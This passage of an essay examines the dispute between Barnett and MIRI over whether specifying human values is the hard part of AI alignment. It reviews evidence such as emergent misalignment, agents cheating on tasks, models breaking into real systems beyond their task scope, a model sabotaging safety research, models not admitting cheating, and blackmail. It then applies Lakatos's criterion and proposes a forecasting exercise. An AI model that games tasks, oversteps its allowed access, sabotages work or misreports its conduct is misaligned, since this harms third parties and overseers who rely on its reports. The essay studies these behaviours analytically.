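OpenAI researchers later found that a misaligned model of this kind could recover after further training on only a few hundred good examples. They also traced much of the behaviour to a pattern of internal activity associated with immoral characters in ordinary text. This suggests that a model can represent many kinds of character, and that training affects which of them it acts as. Developers can use this finding to correct a problem they have noticed, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants,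 as Kovařík did, values that survive whatever happens to a model later.

The same thing can happen when nobody writes bad examples on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, on programming tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in training. When they then asked the model to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of runs. When they instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared.

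A reward model that accidentally rewards cheating may lower the quality of the work and also change how the model being trained behaves elsewhere, so its mistakes are more serious than overoptimisation alone would suggest. Accurate scoring is also more valuable, because a reward model that detects the cheating could penalise it before it spreads.

### How agents behaved in 2026

By late 2026, companies were using language models as agents that work for hours with real tools, so there was much more conduct to examine than in 2023. In December, the security startup Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives an average cheating rate for each of 20 models across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in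 a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

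The worst rate is almost 80 times the best. The models' understanding of right and wrong seems very unlikely to differ by nearly as much. If you described the deleted file to any of them and asked whether the other team would mind, it would very probably answer yes. MIRI's side can therefore argue that a model's conduct depends on more than its understanding.

Barnett's side can argue that developers evidently know how to influence whether a model acts on the values it knows, since the best models almost never cheated. He predicted in 2023 that models would become much more agentic and stay about as corrigible, and the figures for the best models fit that prediction fairly well. However, if each run were independent, an agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating per run would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. A low rate also doesn't show whether a model dislikes cheating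 or has learned that cheating gets penalised.

The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to a goal by going beyond a task's scope or breaking its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. This complicates Barnett's argument, because his value function depends on honest answers. A model may judge imaginary cases honestly and still be unreliable about its own conduct, which is what developers most need to know about when it judges its own work.

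How a model acts can also depend heavily on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Each agent could see a shared record of its teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

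The habit carried over when agents moved to a different problem with an empty record. Of those who had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. People copy their colleagues too, so this doesn't prove that the agents have no values, but it shows that whatever restrains them is weak, since seeing one example is usually enough to overcome it. An agent that behaves well when tested alone may therefore behave differently in a team.

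Other evidence comes from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and bypassed the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than several it had reported earlier.

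In those earlier cases, Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had accidentally connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) identifies four such incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

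Most of the 481 million transcripts that yielded four incidents gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar, so the rate could be far higher when a model did have one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In all of these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally available models.

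One commenter in the 2023 thread predicted that as neural networks move further from their training data, they lose their abilities faster than their alignment, so their outputs become almost random rather than serving some strange goal. If so, an AI in an unfamiliar situation would become useless before it became dangerous. But the agents in the 2026 incidents were still skilled enough to break into real systems while misjudging, or disregarding, what they were allowed to do. This makes the prediction less comforting but doesn't refute it, because a test with a hidden internet connection may not be very far from the training data.

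In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The second problem sounds a lot like Mickey's broom, the kind of failure Barnett hadn't expected from near-future AIs. Retrieving a piece of data at the expense of real organisations is fairly similar to flooding a workshop to fill a cauldron. Barnett can reply that such failures are rare, that the testers had removed the usual safeguards, and that an agent has less reason to hold back if it believes it is in a simulation.

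MIRI's side should also be careful with these cases, because the agents were mostly trying to finish their assigned task, which is different from hiding a goal of their own and waiting for a chance to pursue it. Some of the behaviour looks more like the first row of the table. For example, InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Stealing the answers makes sense if an agent's goal is a high score, but not if its goal is to do what the testers intended.

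In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that minor cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The experiments on emergent misalignment give this some support, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. But doing well on one test doesn't guarantee good conduct on another. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, or the two tests may measure different things, and only running both on the same model would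 show which.

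## How to judge a claim about the hard part when the technology changes

Supervisors often tell research students to find the hard part of a problem and work on it. This is good advice, because progress on the easy parts may be of little use if nobody can solve the rest. But in AI, the judgement of which part is hard can depend on what machines could do at the time. The results of 2026 would have settled more of this dispute if each side had written down, years earlier, which results would count against its view.

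When a new technology seems to make the hard part easy, the people who called it hard can respond in several ways. MIRI's side made five moves in its exchanges with Barnett:

1. They denied that they had ever made the claim.
2. They conceded a side prediction, about how early AI would become good at language.
3. They limited the claim to much stronger systems.
4. They moved the difficulty to another component, from specifying values to making an AI care about them.
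5. They replaced the example, preferring strawberries to Mickey's cauldron.

People can make any of these moves honestly or to avoid admitting a mistake. To tell the difference, it helps to look at what the revised claim predicts.

### Lakatos's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper thought honest scientists should say in advance what would make them give up a theory. Lakatos (1970) replied in *Science as Successful Prediction* that scientists can reasonably keep a theory after one of its predictions fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, one of his main examples was Mercury's orbit, which didn't fit Newton's theory. Astronomers knew this for decades but kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep it.

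Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters refuse to give up a few central claims, called the hard core (unrelated to the hard part of a problem), and adjust their other assumptions when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise, it is degenerating. Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. Marxists, in Lakatos's view, kept explaining their failed predictions afterwards without making successful new ones.

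Lakatos was especially critical of what he called "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation". This means removing a contradiction by changing what a theory's words mean, so that the theory rules out less than before.

Suppose a researcher says there is a 10% chance that an AI well below human level will judge everyday outcomes as well as people do, and a rival says 80%. If such an AI appears, the odds shift towards the rival by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The researcher might reply that the original claim was only about superintelligence, and that 80% had always seemed right for weaker systems. The factor is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the odds don't change. But if no such AI had appeared, the original claim would have shifted the odds towards the researcher by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, while the reinterpreted claim would not have shifted them at all.

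In another argument about MIRI's predictions, a commenter pointed out that this kind of problem affects both sides, since two people who expect the same events right up to a catastrophe can't test their views against each other before then. The commenter thought people who expected catastrophe had made plenty of testable predictions, but mostly against those who doubted that general AI would arrive in their lifetimes. Someone replied that a person who predicts a green sky risks being wrong, while a person who says the sky could be green or not green doesn't. We therefore have to ask what a claim rules out, and whether anyone on the other side expected something different.

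### Applying it to MIRI's side

Lakatos's criterion doesn't help much when someone denies having held the earlier view. If Yudkowsky never thought a superintelligence would have trouble understanding people, he hasn't revised anything, and only the old texts can show whether he thought so. They support his denial, but they also treat specifying values as one hard part of the problem.

In 2024 Yudkowsky anticipated that people would suspect him of "making up post-hoc excuses". His defence was about what he had expected of a superintelligence, so we can't tell from it what he would have predicted in 2007 for a system as weak as GPT-4.

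Bensinger's concession about language is easier to assess, because he plainly admits that a prediction failed. For Lakatos, this would be only the first step, and the next would be to say which other forecasts had changed, so that people could check whether the revised models did better.

In his 2024 exchange with Yudkowsky, Barnett said the charitable interpretation was that Yudkowsky had only ever expected trouble from systems far above GPT-4's level. Barnett thought this was plausible and could mean the existing evidence didn't refute the theory, but he wanted to know what level Yudkowsky had in mind.

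Astronomers once successfully defended a theory in a similar way. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, nobody could see this shift. His supporters could say that the stars were too far away for it to be visible, which implied that better instruments would eventually reveal it. Better instruments did reveal it in 1838.

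MIRI's side could make a comparable claim by naming a capability level and a sign to look for. The suggestion that ordinary engineering methods will fail once people can't supervise an AI's plans is a good start, because researchers can look for tasks where people already can't supervise the plans and check whether the AI behaves worse on them.

Moving the difficulty from specifying values to caring about them does better on Lakatos's criterion. It implies that models can know what people want and still act against it, and MIRI had written in its technical agenda as early as 2014 that working out the intended goal wasn't enough. Models that blackmailed an executive after writing that this was unethical fit the prediction well. However, Barnett had also accepted that inner alignment might be hard, so the result does little to distinguish his view from MIRI's. To distinguish them, MIRI's side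 would have to predict how often models act this way and whether it becomes more common as they improve.

### The strawberry problem

Yudkowsky had used Bensinger's new example for years. The full task is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else.

Each part of the task has a purpose. Copying a strawberry cell by cell would take very advanced technology, so the AI must be highly capable. If it makes the strawberries instead of pursuing something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, or at least very good at following the human idea of doing nothing.

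The strawberry problem makes MIRI's concern clearer than the cauldron example did, since nobody will take it as a prediction that AI can't fill a bucket. But no current system can attempt the strawberry task, so the behavior of these systems can't be evidence against the claim.

One critic doubted that even an aligned AI would pass the test set by the strawberry problem. Roughly 155,000 people die every day, and an AI that cared about them might not be willing to do nothing. The strawberry problem could therefore be harder than the problem people need to solve. The critic also thought copying a strawberry was a very unnatural thing to want above all else, and that it would be hard to raise even a human with that as their main value. If we failed to instil it in an AI, we might learn little about whether we could instil more ordinary goals.

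By Lakatos's standard, this move is mostly protective so far. The example does imply a bold prediction, that developers using current methods could build an AI that can copy the strawberries before they could make it do so safely. But no one can test that until such an AI exists. A less demanding test would help, such as giving an agent a difficult software task that it must complete without changing anything else.

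### Applying it to Barnett's side

Barnett also revised his position. He first emphasized GPT-4's verdicts, then their use as training feedback, and then how well models follow instructions. These claims are related, but evidence for one isn't always evidence for the others. For example, a model might judge outcomes well and still behave badly as an agent.

Barnett did better at making predictions. His 2023 forecasts about models' judgement and corrigibility could both have turned out wrong, and they have held up fairly well for the best models. But they are about systems below superintelligence, and he accepted that alignment might become very difficult above some level of capability. If that happened, he could say he had allowed for it, so he also needs to say where he expects that level to be.

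Barnett later made the charge against MIRI more forcefully. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argued that Yudkowsky and Soares always say their theories were compatible with new evidence, either because they reinterpret old claims or because the claims were vague from the start. They objected to a theory that makes predictions about superintelligence but no testable ones about earlier systems. The three have a stake in the matter, since they were replying to critics of their own work, who say it will destroy the world.

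Their essay also shows how easily either side can fit the same evidence to its own view. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and an episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and thought these were what you would expect if AIs had "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues replied that all six were distinctly human, since people also blackmail one another and Hitler was a person.

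We can't learn much from either interpretation unless someone says beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human. Yudkowsky and Soares did point to models' strange behaviour on inputs designed to confuse them. Barnett and colleagues set these cases aside because they saw no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs. This limits their claim to favourable conditions, much as MIRI's side limits its own claim to stronger systems. Barnett and colleagues' argument would be more convincing if they named some behaviour under ordinary conditions that would change their minds.

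### The tests people proposed

Barnett did propose tests for MIRI's side. In the 2024 exchange he described two observations and asked Yudkowsky whether either would contradict his theory.

One was an AI about as capable as a person at the 99th percentile on long computer tasks. It could learn to play Minecraft well in a few hours, do a variety of remote jobs, and pursue coherent goals for several months. Yet it would let people shut it off or change its weights, and until they did, it would generally carry out instructions as intended, with no sign of blatant misunderstanding or disobedience.

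By late 2026, only part of this has been observed. Agents work for hours with real tools, and developers routinely stop and retrain them. But working for hours falls far short of pursuing a goal for months, and several agents have far exceeded their instructions, which violates Barnett's condition about disobedience. Acceptance of shutdown should have been a separate test, because an agent that oversteps its task but always stops when told to is evidence against one of MIRI's worries and for another.

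Barnett's other observation was that, after AI had spread through the economy and sped up research, shops would sell strawberries identical down to their cells and no catastrophe would have happened. Nobody sells such strawberries today. Barnett's version differs from Yudkowsky's problem because many companies and AI systems could develop the technology together, without anyone building a single AI that could do the whole task and then stop. It tests whether people can survive technology that advanced, which arguably matters more.

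In an earlier discussion, Barnett asked what people would conclude if, between 2024 and 2029, someone built a household robot that cleaned a room well, broke no vases, respected basic moral norms and let people shut it down at any time. In 2019 Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had written about robots that break things while cleaning because their designers forgot to include a preference for leaving things intact. They said they weren't discussing how well a robot would cope with unfamiliar situations. Barnett thought building such a robot would solve a substantial part of the problem as they had described it, but he expected many people on LessWrong to reply that they had never considered it the hard part.

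Another commenter remembered someone warning at the time that a method might work for cleaning robots but stop helping before AI reached superintelligence. Barnett took this as a call for methods that would keep working, not as a claim that cleaning robots were easy to align. His distinction is fair, but the warning shows that at least one person thought the example had limited importance before language models became capable.

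Nobody appears to have demonstrated a robot that meets all of Barnett's conditions in ordinary homes, and his period has three years left. Software agents are a rough equivalent. The agent that deleted another team's file to free storage treated that file almost exactly as the clumsy robot treats a vase. The best models rarely do such things, so developers have made substantial progress on this problem but haven't eliminated it.

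### Asking a model from before 1990

Soares proposed a test in 2023, after Barnett asked him what models would still be unable to do by 2028. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990, or on text that excludes everything written by people in the alignment community, and then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. Soares didn't expect the next few models to come up with an idea like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), or any other way of pointing an AI at human values indirectly.

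The cut-off matters because a modern model can repeat what Yudkowsky wrote. A model trained without those texts would have to notice that goodness is hard to describe directly and work out an alternative. Soares thought success would be at least some evidence that the model could have fairly deep and original thoughts on the subject, but he didn't think it would show that anyone could safely rely on the model's idea of human values.

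Researchers have since trained several models on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1931. The researchers tested how surprising later events were to the model and whether it could learn to write computer programs from examples. Even with 100 attempts at each problem, its correct programs were all one line long or small changes to the examples it had seen. In one, it reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

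Nobody appears to have given such a model Soares's test, and talkie would be a poor candidate. Its training text includes nothing written about computers after 1930, and it is much weaker than the models Soares had in mind. If it failed to invent CEV, we would learn almost nothing about whether better models could. Levine and colleagues planned to train a model at GPT-3's level by the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

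Copyright would also make a model with a 1990 cut-off harder to build. Levine and colleagues stopped at the end of 1930 because American works up to then are out of copyright, while most text from the next 60 years isn't.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge can leak into the training data. Some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations leaked into Talkie, even though its makers tried to filter out modern text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checks on this and similar models using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The models generally assigned lower probability to text about events after their cut-off, but this wasn't enough to rule out leaks, so the researchers also asked the models direct questions about the events. Soares's test would require checking for leaks from a few essays about AI, which would be much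 harder to detect than leaks about a world war.

Leaks can also occur after the main training. When Levine and colleagues taught talkie to follow instructions, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. A modern judge could reward answers that resemble modern ideas about AI, even if talkie had never read about them. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1990 isn't a safe alternative to training, because such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments*.

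### What the participants learned

A year later, Barnett thought he should have checked every paragraph of his post for possible misreadings, because people had misread it in a predictable direction. He was frustrated that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all misread it this way at first and that readers had upvoted their replies.

One reader who had misread Barnett said their eyes had "glazed over" the paragraph in which he explained the difference between understanding values and specifying them. Many of his other sentences sounded as if he had missed MIRI's distinction, so the reader assumed he had. A writer who departs from a familiar argument in one important respect probably needs to say so near the beginning and give an example that the familiar argument doesn't cover.

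Seth Herd criticized the post's execution partly because of the discussion that followed. He thought the discussion had made essentially no progress on why some people who study alignment think it is very hard and others think it is fairly easy, which he considered perhaps the most important question available. He thought a later series of fictional dialogues between a pessimist and an optimist had refined the main questions much better.

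Martin Randall wrote that noticing you have changed your mind is an underrated skill. He found this easy for his teenage years but much harder for his twenties and thirties, and he suspected that he shared the defensiveness he saw in others. In middle age, he wrote, your experience is supposed to be what you contribute, and you lose some of it if you conveniently forget what you used to believe.

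Two researchers who answered Barnett's complaint about the 2019 robot example showed what a better record looks like. Shah wrote that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought the problem was to construct a utility function for an AI, a view he called "clearly wrong". He said he changed his mind around the middle of 2019, and warned that his account made the process look tidier than it had been.

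Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, thought his old writings held up better than most. But he also said he had wrongly expected reinforcement learning to use most of the computing power in training, and that this had made alignment look harder to him. Unlike most people in the dispute, he could check his memory against numerical forecasts, which he had made in 2018. For instance, he had put a 7.5% chance on developers building transformative AI by 2028 by training it with reinforcement learning on short tasks.

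### An exercise for a supervisor and a student

A supervisor could give a student the sentence "specifying human values is hard" and ask for a record that someone could have kept before GPT-4. The student has to split the sentence into separate claims, date each one, state how capable an AI it applies to, and name an observation that would count against it. The result might look like this:

| Claim | Date and nearest MIRI text | Capability level | What would count against it |
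|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write out human values by hand | 2014, the technical agenda | Any | A hand-written rule matches people's verdicts on new cases |
| An AI can't learn ordinary moral judgement from examples while it is still weak | 2008, *Magical Categories* | Below human level | A weak AI judges new cases about as well as an average person |
| A learned judge fails when an AI searches for outcomes it scores highly | 2016, the talk about smiles | Any AI that can search widely, and worse for stronger ones | The highest-scoring outcomes are still good after a long search |
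| An AI that knows the intended goal may not pursue it | 2014, the technical agenda | Agents that work for days with little supervision | Agents almost always do what their users intend, even when cheating would score higher |
| A small error in an AI's values ruins the future | 2009, *Value is Fragile* | Superintelligence | A superintelligence with slightly wrong values produces a good future |

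The student has to supply most of the capability levels and observations, because the old texts rarely give them. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, for example, doesn't say that weak AI systems would be unable to learn a concept from examples. The student should mark that claim as an interpretation and, if possible, ask Yudkowsky whether he accepts it.

With this record, Barnett could have opened in October 2023 by saying that GPT-4 counted against the claim about learning from examples. He would not have needed to discuss whether MIRI expected AI to understand people, because the record doesn't contain that claim for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky could have accepted Barnett's point or denied ever holding the claim, and they could have settled the denial by checking one entry and its source text.

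Yudkowsky could then have pointed out that GPT-4 hadn't tested whether a capable agent would pursue the intended goal, and Barnett would have agreed. Soares could have raised his concern about concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for" when discussing the claim about searching. Barnett couldn't have answered him with GPT-4's responses to moral dilemmas, because the record requires that claim to be judged by the results of a long search.

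They would still have disagreed about how much the failed claim mattered. To make this visible, the supervisor can ask the student to estimate, as of 2022, the chance of overcoming each obstacle. Suppose the student says 50% for learning moral judgement from examples, 60% for making the judge withstand a search, and 30% for getting an agent to pursue the intended goal. If these are independent and nothing else can go wrong, the chance of overcoming all three is

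0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 9%.

GPT-4 raises the first figure to nearly 100% and the total to about 18%. Barnett could say the chance of success had doubled, and Yudkowsky could say failure was still more than 80% likely. But if the student had started with 95% for learning moral judgement, the total would only have risen from about 17% to 18%. Bensinger remembers MIRI's view as close to this, while Barnett reads the old texts as suggesting a much lower starting figure. If they had written down a figure in 2022, they could have used it to work out how much each of them ought to change his mind.

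The claim about superintelligence needs more work, because the only evidence against it would arrive too late to be useful. The supervisor can ask the student for an earlier sign, such as whether small errors in a model's values lead to worse results as the model becomes more capable. If the student can't find one, the record should say that the claim is currently untestable. When either of them changes their mind, they should add a new dated entry and leave the old one unchanged.
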